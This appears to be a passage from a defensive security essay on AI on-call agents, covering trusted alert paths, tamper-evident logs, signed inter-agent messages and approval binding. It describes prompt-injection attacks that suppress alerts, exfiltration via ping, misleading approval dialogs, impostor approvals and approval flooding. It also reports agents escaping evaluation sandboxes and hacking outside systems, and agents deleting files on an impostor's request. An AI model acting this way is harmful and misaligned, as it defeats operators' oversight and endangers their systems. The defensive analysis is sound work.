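The rule for messages in FIDES allows untrusted text in an alert but requires the decision to send it to be trusted. The on-call agent can rarely meet that requirement, because it decides whether to page somebody by reading logs and tickets, which can contain text written by outsiders. Applied strictly, the rule would never let the agent page anyone in response to a customer's complaint.

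Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Nearly all of an on-call agent's work is data-dependent, so AgentDojo's averages are a poor guide to how much of that work the agent could still do under policy checks.

FIDES has a mechanism for such tasks. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the agent to check three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model queries the quarantined model about whether any of them does, and trusted code restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but it can carry only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The operator's policy can therefore let the agent create the event based on it. Costa and colleagues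 left this mechanism out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

Limiting the answer to one bit severely restricts an attacker who wants to steal data or redirect a payment. At worst, he can cause an unwanted meeting. But when the question is whether the logs show an attack on the refund form, the answer determines whether an alert is sent, so he can suppress the alert by changing that one bit. He doesn't need to change the recipient, the tool or the message.

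The paper acknowledges a related weakness. An e-mail could cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and the main model would then pass on an empty message through a valid call. The paper proposes also requiring trusted arguments, but this would again block alerts that the looser rule was meant to let through.

An implicit flow occurs when data influences which actions a program takes. FIDES does not cover implicit flows, by design. Its formal guarantee concerns secrets, and Costa and colleagues explain that blocking implicit flows of secrets would essentially forbid an agent to use any publicly visible tool after reading something confidential. The equivalent rule for trust would forbid the agent to page anyone after reading a ticket.

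Dividing the work between two agents doesn't remove the problem either. AWS advises separating the agent that takes trusted actions from the one that reads untrusted content, and giving the reader only read access. The payment company could do this and have the reader report yes or no to a second agent that can call page(). A planted ticket could then influence page() only through the reader's answer, but whether an alert is sent would still depend on that answer.

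The company can do better by treating yes and no differently. Let R be true when a rule over trusted data detects a problem, and let M be true when the model thinks there is one. Many companies would like a model to filter out noise, so that an engineer is paged only if both agree:

page if R and M

An attacker who can make M false silences every alert. The alternative lets the model add alerts but never remove them:

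page if R or M

If the rules alone detect 80 of 100 serious incidents and planted text silences the model every time, the second arrangement still warns of 80 incidents, while the first warns of none. In information-flow terms, the second arrangement is a form of endorsement, in which an operator accepts selected untrusted data for a defined purpose. Here, the model's output may wake an engineer even if untrusted text influenced it, but it cannot suppress an alert from the rules.

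Because a check on page() never runs when the model stays silent, trusted code has to evaluate R on its own schedule.

The second arrangement gives up the filtering that many companies buy such an agent for, and an attacker can still cause false alarms by making M true. It also gives no protection for the other 20 incidents, which only a complaint or an odd phrase in a log would reveal. For those, the company still depends on the model's judgement.

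Choosing good inputs for R is also hard. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It based its decision on a large transaction amount, which had a trusted label, without opening the untrusted subject line, so the policy allowed the change. An on-call rule could likewise use refund totals and ignore customers' explanations. But although the bank records the amount, somebody else chooses it. A customer who knows the threshold can stay under it by splitting one large refund into twenty small ones, and the log will still be accurate.

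### Wrong policies, lost work and slow adoption

Trusted code enforces its policy even when the policy contains mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places. The check worked as written, but its list of exceptions wrongly included ping, which tests whether another machine responds. Ping first looks up the machine's name, so text planted in a code file could get the agent to put a stolen password or key in that name, and the lookup would deliver it to the attacker.

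Long policies make such errors more likely, and engineers may want a model to write them from a description in English. According to the same paper, existing methods mostly leave this translation to a model without validating the result. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" have no exact counterpart in a formal rule, and neither does "serious", which the severity floor is meant to capture. The page() policy is at least short enough, at six lines, for an engineer to read, and the company can replay last year's incidents to see where the floor would have been too low.

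According to the paper, an operator can also tighten an explicit policy safely. As long as the enforcement stays the same, narrowing the set of permitted actions never permits something that the old policy excluded. This holds for prohibited actions, but a company also needs some pages to reach somebody. Each new restriction on page() could also block a true alert, so the company should test a tighter policy for lost alerts as carefully as for blocked attacks.

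A more fundamental objection is that capable agents will get around any enclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped theirs during internal evaluations, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to send requests to the internet and to communicate between runs that were meant to be isolated, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the enclosure was incomplete because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf and nothing checked those requests. That is a fair account of the cause, but it also shows how easily a skilled company can overlook a way out. A pager gateway does only one thing, so it is much easier to inspect than a general package service.

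The research systems reduce the number of legitimate tasks agents complete, as the AgentDojo figures show, and so did AIRGuard's software checks. Some of this loss is intended. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a strict policy ought to prevent. The page() policy should prevent far less work than FIDES, because it corrects a call where FIDES would block it and doesn't restrict what the agent may read. Nobody appears to have measured the lost work for an alerting tool.

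Companies have been slow to adopt these controls. AWS's *Agentic security* says that 80% of organisations have adopted AI but only 10% govern it, figures that Help Net Security attributes to McKinsey. "Govern" could mean many things, so we can't tell from the 10% how many companies check individual tool calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let them contest it afterwards.

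Part of the reason is that tracking labels takes work. Costa and colleagues had to write wrappers around AgentDojo's tools to do it, and a company would have to do the same for every log source and ticket system it uses. Simple rules on tool calls are easier to adopt because software for writing and evaluating them already exists. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends Cedar and Open Policy Agent, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI Building Not Security for AI Buildings* describes a commercial product that applies Cedar rules to agents and can start by denying everything. A rota lookup and a severity floor need no taint labels, so the payment company could have most of the page() policy running long before it could run FIDES.

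The Australian Signals Directorate is more cautious about agents in general and recommends using them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Its guidance combines enforcement with measures inside the model's context, such as a clear ranking of instructions and filters for injected text. The Directorate says that input controls can only partially mitigate the risks. It also tells operators to configure agents to stop and escalate to a human when uncertain. This is a sound default for an agent that edits files or moves money. But if planted text can also suppress or distort the escalation, the agent stops and nobody finds out why, so an operator who relies on this default has to protect the escalation route at least as well as the tools it backs up.

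## Alert paths the agent cannot write to or switch off

In the 1960s, anyone could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into it, because the tones that controlled the telephone switches travelled on the same line as callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it couldn't stop this kind of fraud altogether until control signals had a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains. Signalling System No. 7, which separated the two, became standard in the 1980s, and playing tones into a phone no longer worked. Engineers call the old arrangement in-band signalling and the new one out-of-band signalling.

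Nobody yet knows how to split a language model in this way, because operators want the data it reads to affect what it does, but they can still split the alerting channel. A customer's ticket can influence anything the payment company's agent writes, so the company needs at least one route to the engineer's phone that doesn't go through the model.

### A second route to the engineer

The page() policy corrects alerts that the agent sends, but the company also has to cover the ones it doesn't send. A fuller design has five parts:

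1. Detectors page the engineer directly. A detector is an ordinary program that applies a fixed test, such as whether more than 5% of card payments have failed. It has its own credential for the paging service.
2. The agent may add alerts and attach context to a detector's alert, but it can't remove, delay or lower one.
3. The gateway that carries the agent's tool calls reports what the agent did, using its own record.
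4. A timer pages the engineer if a regular signal from any of these programs fails to arrive.
5. The programs write to append-only records, which accept new entries but no changes or deletions.

The add-but-not-remove rule takes some work to enforce, because paging software offers many ways to quiet an alert without deleting it. A user can acknowledge the alert, which stops the phone ringing, or resolve it, reassign it, or merge it with another. A user can also act in advance, by declaring a maintenance window when the software holds alerts back or by raising the detector's threshold. The company has to deny the agent all of these for any alert that a detector opened, so it can't give the agent unrestricted access to a tool like PagerDuty's manage_incidents.

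If a detector sent its alerts only to an on-call agent such as PagerDuty's, and humans relied on the agent to pass them on, planted text could make the agent withhold an alert without any tool call. The detector should therefore ring the engineer's phone at the same time as it notifies the agent.

In the 2 a.m. attack, the engineer might still believe the agent's story about test traffic and go back to bed. The detector can limit the harm by ringing again after 20 minutes if the failure rate hasn't fallen.

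### Requiring both signals or either one

Suppose the detectors catch 90% of malicious events. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example. For the agent, take the 68% suppression rate that false claims of authority achieved against undefended labels in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which leaves 32% of malicious events flagged. If the two make their errors independently, the share of events that produce an alert is:

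- if an alert needs both signals: 0.90 × 0.32 = 0.288, or about 29%
- if either signal is enough: 1 − (0.10 × 0.68) = 0.932, or about 93%

Requiring both the detectors and the agent is much worse than having no agent, since the detectors alone would catch 90%. If either is enough, the attacked agent still adds about three percentage points to that.

The errors probably aren't independent, because an event that is hard for a rule to recognise may also be hard for a model. But however the errors overlap, the first layout catches at most the 32% that the agent flags, and the second catches at least the detectors' 90%.

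A more resistant agent narrows the gap. Structured prompting cut the suppression rate in the same study to 15%, so the agent would flag 85%. The first layout, which requires both, would then catch 76.5%, still worse than using the detectors alone. The second would catch 98.5%.

The first layout does reduce false alarms. Suppose 10,000 harmless events occur each day, and the detectors wrongly flag 20 of them and the agent wrongly flags 30. If either signal can trigger an alert, the engineer gets about 50 false alarms a day. If an alert needs both, and the errors are again independent, he gets about one every 17 days. A company that can't handle 50 a day could let the agent filter alerts from its noisiest minor rules, but not from its severe ones. A planted ticket could then suppress alerts from those minor rules.

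### Alarms for missing signals

A crashed detector sends no alerts, so to the engineer it looks as if nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals. If the refund detector sends one every minute, a timer on another machine can page the engineer after five minutes without one, even if an attacker crashed the detector to prevent alerts.

A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. An agent misled by a false ticket will keep sending heartbeats, so the company should also check that the agent is doing its work. For example, the company could require the agent to record a decision on every ticket within 15 minutes. Trusted code would compare the tickets received with the recorded decisions and raise an alarm about any ticket without one.

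It is better to make that comparison with code than with a model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a coding-safety benchmark in which agents failed to do something required more often than they did something forbidden. Off-the-shelf models used as monitors found at most 49% of what they should have on coding and terminal tasks.

The list comparison would catch a ticket that the agent skipped, but not one that it wrongly judged harmless. The company could test the agent's judgement by feeding it an invented serious incident every hour and raising an alarm if the agent didn't report it. This test would detect an agent that had stopped reporting anything, but would miss an attack that affected only the agent's view of one customer's refunds.

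### Records the agent does not write

The next morning, the engineer may want to know what the agent read and whom it tried to page. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record of what the agent did. Such records can be wrong even without an attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records were missing tool calls, for this reason or one other.

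The log also needs protection from the agent's tools. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite. The paper recommends allowing only the runtime to write to the log and using storage that is append-only or at least reveals tampering.

A hash chain is a common way to reveal tampering. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from that entry's contents, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. *Right to History* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that protects the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Public logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so anyone can check, without reading the whole log, that a certificate is in it and that nobody has rewritten the log. In earlier research that the paper cites,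 a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Keeping records for agents also takes little space and time. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the average record took up 524 bytes, and most kinds of record took less than 25 microseconds to write.

A hash chain protects a record only from changes made after it is written. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others, and the harness's own hash chain still verified in all 28.

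*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows why no improvement to the seal can fix this. Suppose the agent sent two proper pages last night and logged both. If it had also sent customer data to an outsider and left that message out of its log, the log would be identical, so no test of the log alone can establish that every message was proper. A gateway that every message has to pass through would have a record of the third one.

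Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an agent's signed log lists three external e-mails with attachments, while the mail gateway's record lists four. An auditor still can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because people may have used the same account. The payment company should therefore have its gateway record which program made each call, as well as the account.

Dai and colleagues built an independent record of this kind. It covered everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Code then compared it with the harness's record to find entries the harness had left out or made up. On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed beforehand, this comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had made and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. When models looked for alterations by reading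 only the harness's record, the best one noticed about half.

In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so that log also showed a pass. The process log still had the test's exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed. For the same reason, a pager gateway should record whether the paging service delivered each page, rather than rely on what the agent was told.

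These tests used five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, and they assume the company running the system is honest. An attacking model that knew the comparison rules got past them in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change to the rules then stopped this attack.

With such a record, the gateway can write the morning report itself. It might report, for example, that the agent opened 41 tickets, ran 12 log searches and sent no pages. The report would be accurate even if a ticket had misled the agent all night. The engineer couldn't learn from it whether the agent should have paged him, but he might well ask why 41 tickets led to no pages.

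### Signed messages between agents

Some companies divide this kind of work among several agents, so agents use each other's messages as evidence. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. An orchestrator assigned tasks to agents responsible for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The system prompts instructed the agents to reject unauthorised requests.

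The researchers defined 14 kinds of attack and wrote 50 texts for each, revising those that failed in early rounds. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all old models by 2026, and reported the highest success rate among the three. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. When prompts were the only protection, attacks planted in tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

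Four of the six agents, or 67%, were vulnerable to at least one attack. The sample is small, and the percentage may partly reflect which agents the researchers chose to attack. Their list names four agents as specific targets, while the compliance and output agents could be targeted only by the two kinds of attack aimed at any agent.

Paul and Nandy then tested role-bound tools, where a gateway lets each agent use only the tools its role requires. The gateway blocked every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. But attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time, because a misleading message doesn't require a forbidden tool.

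Message signing was much more effective against these attacks. Each message carried a history of the agents that had contributed to it and a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Agents set aside any unsigned message. The success rate of attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, and each message took three milliseconds longer.

The paper doesn't explain why signing worked so well. An agent that has followed a planted instruction still has its key, so its harmful messages should carry valid signatures, yet they failed. The paper also credits signing with preventing only three of the four kinds of attack between agents. The fourth, which fills the receiving agent's context with long text, succeeded 28% of the time at first. If signing had left it unaffected, the average across the four kinds could not have fallen below 7%, but it fell to 2.8%. That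 result is better evidence that signing stops forged messages than that it stops false messages from a genuine agent.

Signing was one of four defences in the study, along with role-bound tools, a message filter and a detector for unusual communication. Paul and Nandy report that all four together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates they give for each kind of attack average about 3.2% rather than 4.2%, but the reduction is large either way. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defences.

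A signed message can still be false, because the signature proves only who sent it. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) generated 926 messages from agents running real tools, of which 712 contained lies, such as a false claim that tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643 of the lies, or 90.3%. A receiver using Ghosh's protocol, which counts a claim as proven only if it comes with evidence from a log that the agent can't write to, accepted ten. Since Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, the comparison may favour his protocol.

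All ten lies cited evidence that had once been true, such as a test suite that passed before someone broke the code. An alerting system would have to check the age of its evidence too, because proof that payments were working at 1 a.m. is weak evidence that they were working at 2 a.m. The protocol also can't prove that something didn't happen, since the sender chooses which records to show. If an agent reports that nothing went wrong overnight, the company has no evidence beyond that report unless the detectors also show no problems.

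In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models asked for the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials in which a request came with an invalid proof. A gate outside the model checked the proofs in code and blocked all of the models' requests in these trials. The gate could still let through a false claim with a valid proof from a compromised signer.

What gets signed, and when, therefore matters. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) studied signed lists of a user's requirements that agents passed to one another. Many of the remaining errors were accurate quotations with the wrong status. In 54 of 139 items, a preference had become a requirement before anyone signed the list. For alerts, the detector should sign its finding before any model reads it. The agent could then forward the finding whole, but shortening or rewording it would invalidate the signature.

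### Duplicates, limits and blind spots

If the detector and the agent can each page the engineer, one failure may produce two alerts. Trusted code can merge them, but it should match them on fields that customers can't write, such as the service name and the time. Otherwise an attacker could word a ticket so that the alert about his refunds merges with a minor one that the engineer has already acknowledged. The merged alert should also keep the higher severity and page the engineer again if the severity rises.

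A rate limit protects the engineer from getting too many pages, but it can discard the one he needs. Suppose the agent may send five pages a night, and one night planted tickets cause 40 false pages while a real problem causes one true page. If the pages come in random order, the true page has a 12% chance of being among the first five. An attacker can reduce that chance to zero by sending his tickets early in the evening.

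The company can make a limit on pages safer in three ways. It can count the detectors' pages separately, so that a flood from the agent can't use up their allowance. It can also limit the pages that any one customer's tickets cause. Finally, once the agent reaches its limit, the gateway can hold further pages in a list and send the engineer one last page with the number waiting. An attacker with many accounts can still hide a real alert in that list. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also leaves flooding unsolved in its design.

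The detectors' assumed 90% detection rate is an average over many events, but an attacker can choose which events to cause. If he knows the thresholds and stays below them, the detectors catch nothing he does, and the share of his events that produce an alert falls from 93% to 32%, the rate for the agent alone.

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect fixed rules to have particular trouble detecting attacks on language models. Conventional software usually fails with explicit symptoms that engineers can describe in advance, but a misled model's output may look wrong only in context. They still want continuous monitoring of the whole application because they don't expect any model to become immune. They list tampering with telemetry among the threats, so the detectors' inputs also need protection.

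A second model could read the same logs and tickets and catch what the first one misses. If planted text stopped each model from flagging malicious events 68% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 54% of those events. If the same text always fooled both, they would flag only 32%. Similar models probably share many errors, so the actual share may be closer to 32%. The operator also has to protect the second model from injection, according to Schneier on Security. In *Signed but Not Safe*, the violation rate under attack was about 20 percentage points higher for a system that left the final check to a model than for one that used signed requirements and code.

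A second model is more useful if it reads different evidence. The company could give it only numbers that its own servers produce, with neutral names in place of anything a customer wrote, as AIOpsShield does. That model would miss an attack that only a customer's complaint reveals, but customers could not send it instructions or false explanations.

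## Approval requests and the action that actually runs

Suppose the payment company's agent decides at 2 a.m. that restarting a database would fix the failed payments. The policy check on its tools holds any restart call until the engineer on duty approves it. His phone shows a request to restart the reporting database, which nobody uses at night, so he presses Approve. But the held call is for the main payments database, and the restart interrupts every card payment in progress.

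The engineer approved a request that the model wrote, but he never saw the call that the harness ran. His approval protects the company only if the request describes the call correctly, nobody else can answer the request, and his answer permits no other call.

### Responsibility for a misleading dialog

Security researchers have shown that approval dialogs written by an agent can misdescribe the action that runs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports. According to the article, Anthropic classed the researchers' reports as informational in 2025, and Microsoft closed another without a fix because the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability.

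*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes tests of six coding assistants on projects where a harmless-looking file name pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. In several of the assistants, the approval dialog showed only the harmless name. In Claude Code, the model had identified the real target in its reasoning, but the dialog left it out. Two other assistants changed the file before the approval buttons appeared, so the user could only undo the edit, and one never asked for approval.

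Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its "current threat model". The user had confirmed that he trusted the project's directory before the session began, and had then approved the edit. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, so approval of a misnamed file is "formally present but substantively empty". AWS, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it. AWS says most customers need not act because the fix installs automatically. The makers of Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published.

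Wiz and Anthropic also differ on when Claude Code improved. Wiz found that recent versions warn users before writing to sensitive files in this way. Anthropic replied that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and neither statement explains the difference.

Anthropic's argument has some force for a programmer, who chooses which projects to open and could be harmed in other ways by opening a malicious one. It is much weaker for the on-call engineer, because he never chose to trust the customer who wrote the ticket and, at 2 a.m., has little to go on except the request. Whoever builds the approval system therefore has to make sure the request describes the action correctly.

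### Confirmation from an impostor

A correct description is no use if the wrong person approves it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, recount three cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers tried to mislead working agents:

- A tester changed his display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave away administrative access.
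- Two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail that claimed to come from their owner. To check, they asked the owner's Discord account, which might also have been compromised, to confirm its own identity.
- An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then asked again. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

All of these agents looked for some evidence of identity, but they looked where an impostor could supply it. The payment company's agent would make this mistake if it received a ticket claiming to come from the head of payments and checked by replying to the ticket, because an impostor who wrote the ticket could also answer the reply.

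Kodathala and colleagues compare approval to two-factor login, where a user enters a password and a one-time code. The code is a second factor only if an attacker who has the password can't easily get the code as well. If a user types both into the same fake website, they provide no more protection than a password alone. For agents, the researchers propose that a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval must be bound to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition. A one-time code fails the second because it doesn't specify which action it permits.

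European payment rules already impose something like the second condition. When a customer pays remotely, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. A stolen code for a €20 payment to a bookshop therefore can't authorise a €2,000 payment to somebody else.

Payee and amount identify most payments, but an agent can do harm through other arguments, such as the body of an e-mail or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues compared an approval card showing only payee and amount with one showing every argument. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against the short card and 6% against the full one. An approval therefore has to cover the whole call, and the approver has to be able to see all of it.

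### From the proposed call to the signature

The researchers built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that does this. In their example, a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to his boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls. It describes the action as sending the report to the boss, which is true but leaves out the blind copy.

1. The gateway reduces the call to a canonical description, a standard form that removes differences in spelling and layout. The description lists the tool, the kind of effect, every argument and every recipient, including the blind copy. It excludes the agent's explanation.
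2. The gateway computes a hash of the description, which changes if any detail changes. It stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. Trusted code renders a card from the description and shows it on the user's phone, by a route that doesn't pass through the agent. The title names both addresses, and a note warns that there are two recipients. The agent's explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
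4. If the user approves, a passkey on his phone signs a challenge that commits to the hash. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the device, so the agent can't sign in his place.
5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once. If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the hashes don't match and nothing runs.

The rendering in step 3 shows the user the blind copy. If the agent instead added the blind copy after the user had approved an e-mail without one, step 5 would stop the copy from being sent. Trusted rendering and effect binding therefore protect against different attacks, and a system with only one is still vulnerable to the attacks the other prevents.

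In simplified notation, the gateway computes:

```
d = hash(canonical description)
c = hash(version tag, d, approval number, random value, g)
```

The phone signs c, which depends on d, so the signature covers every detail of the action. The approval number and random value tie the signature to one request, so the agent can't reuse it for a later one. If the user ticks "allow similar", g is the hash of a standing permission with fixed limits. Otherwise, g is empty.

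The gateway also has to stop the agent from hiding information inside the arguments. It makes invisible characters visible, warns when it shortens a long value, and keeps agent-chosen argument names separate from the gateway's own labels. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list.

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a security protocol for attacks over any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that a call runs only if the user approved it, under three assumptions: the user decides from the trusted part of the card, only he can register his first passkey, and the page on his phone shows the card that matches the challenge. When the researchers dropped any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack. The last assumption is necessary because the passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the user relies on the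 page to show him what he is signing.

None of the cryptography is new. The researchers say that Microsoft's approval design and Google's protocol for agent payments already bind approvals well. The way requests are displayed is less reliable. Google's sample card, for example, shows a name the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same. In a test of the Model Context Protocol's standard form for questions to users, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests.

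Many agent toolkits don't bind approvals well to actions either. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where Kodathala and colleagues could measure it, the action could change between approval and execution. In five, an action approved once could run twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the agent. The payment company could then pay the same refund twice. These results describe the toolkits' standard features, and a careful developer can add protections around them.

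### Results with simulated and AI approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU with simple programs that imitate careful, careless or tired approvers, and with language models asked to approve or refuse requests. No people took part in the tests.

The researchers tested effect binding by changing an action after approval, replaying a used approval, extending an approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a file path. All four attacks succeeded every time against an approval that covered a whole run or session, and none succeeded against ASU. Since the gateway runs only the call it has stored, these results show mainly that the software works as intended.

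The tests of rendering say more about the person or model that reads the card:

| Test | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded against a flawless simulated approver | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that succeeded against one who believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| Attacks that 15 language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the same models refused | 0% | 16% |

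The first two rows come from 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack in AgentDojo. In each, the agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The flawless approver compared everything on the card with what the task required. A tired engineer won't check that carefully, so 3% is close to the best possible result. The attacks that still succeeded all used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

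In the second row, the card still displayed the agent's explanation in its untrusted box, and the accurate details around it did not help an approver who believed that text. Removing the explanation cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 5%. But an engineer deciding whether to restart a database needs a reason to do it, and without the explanation the card tells him only what the restart would affect. The company could replace the agent's explanation with its detectors' findings, such as the share of card payments that have failed.

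For the last two rows, 15 models from nine vendors judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. All 15 approved the e-mail with the hidden recipient when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Even a very capable model can't object to a second recipient that the description leaves out. Most of the models were only weeks or months old, and newer models did not solve the problem. Gemini 4 Argon did best from the descriptions but caught only 52% of attacks.

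The card was least effective when the attacker replaced one value with another that looked plausible. The models saw the wrong value but accepted it in 12% of those cases. An engineer who doesn't remember which of two similarly named databases is which could likewise approve the wrong one, even when the card names it correctly.

The 16% rate of wrongly refused requests is probably an overestimate. The researchers used placeholders instead of real message text, and the models objected to a placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss. But more detail gives an approver more reasons to refuse, and at the payment company, a wrong refusal could prolong an outage.

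Moving the approval to a separate phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a second device or a signature. The results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons in one set of tests and in all of the AgentDojo tests. The three differences arose because only ASU offered the "allow similar" option. That option helped an attentive approver, but with a careless one it raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%, because one bad approval also covered later actions.

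The phone may still be useful, because no test let the attacker take over the computer's display. An attacker who did so could alter a card shown there but not one on the phone. A passkey's signature also lets an auditor check later what the user's device approved. The payment company's engineer is in bed and has to answer by phone anyway, so the company gets these benefits with little extra effort.

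### Floods of approval requests

An attacker who can't forge an approval can make the agent keep asking until the engineer gives in. As with alert floods, the volume wears him down, but here a single careless approval can cause damage.

Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. An attacker who sends 20 requests then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one approved. If the gateway locks the agent out after three refusals, the chance falls to 27% (1 − 0.9^3). That is still far from safe, and a tired engineer's error rate may rise with each request.

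ASU allows one pending approval card per session, merges identical requests, limits how often the agent can ask, and locks it out after three refusals. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them, depending on how often the researchers assumed an approver would miss a problem. None of the seven toolkits where they could test flooding limited requests within a run, and in five of them the model could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

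As with a limit on pages, planted tickets could trigger the lockout before a real emergency. The company should tell the engineer when a lockout begins and apply it only to approval requests, not to alerts.

Asking less often could keep the engineer more attentive, but only if the remaining requests are the important ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes less careful with every request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31%, but most of those successes were actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation supports measuring fatigue in real engineers before choosing a policy.

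### Commands that trusted code cannot explain

A trusted approval card can show only what the code that interprets the action can determine about it. An e-mail's recipients and subject are easy to display, but a shell command may start a program whose effects nobody can determine from the command alone.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, addressed this problem in June, before the ASU work appeared. His proposal, consent integrity, adapts an older requirement for digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign". It has four conditions:

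- Trusted code works out what to show from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
- The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as data leaving the machine or files disappearing for good.
- The agent can't draw over the display or answer it.
- Nothing except the displayed action runs under the approval.

The second condition can't be fully met, because no program can work out the effects of every other program. Weng therefore requires only that the code report to the user when it can't explain a command, and never present that command as safe.

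He tested a prototype on 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary system tools. The prototype gave a specific warning about 405 of them, or 30%, and marked another 792, or 60%, as impossible to inspect. It passed the remaining 10% without a warning because they all used tools on its list of trusted programs, which don't trigger a prompt unless the code finds something dangerous.

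Shortening that list would let fewer abuses through, but the prototype already asked too often. It marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because they used tools that weren't on the list. This label was more common on normal commands than on abuses, so an engineer who saw it would learn almost nothing about the danger and would soon ignore it. Weng concludes that such a program can let fewer commands through silently if it asks more often, but it can't avoid both silent passes and extra prompts.

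The prototype only interprets commands and binds approvals. It assumes that every action passes through it and that the agent can't tamper with the display, which are both hard to ensure on a programmer's computer. The payment company can avoid much of the difficulty by not giving its agent a shell. A tool such as restart_database(name) has one argument, which trusted code can look up and describe in plain words.

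### Effects that the approved command does not name

Binding an approval to a call guarantees that the approved call is the one that runs, but the call can have effects that its text doesn't mention. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured this in September with Claude Code. There was no attacker, and the agent's context contained nothing meant to mislead it.

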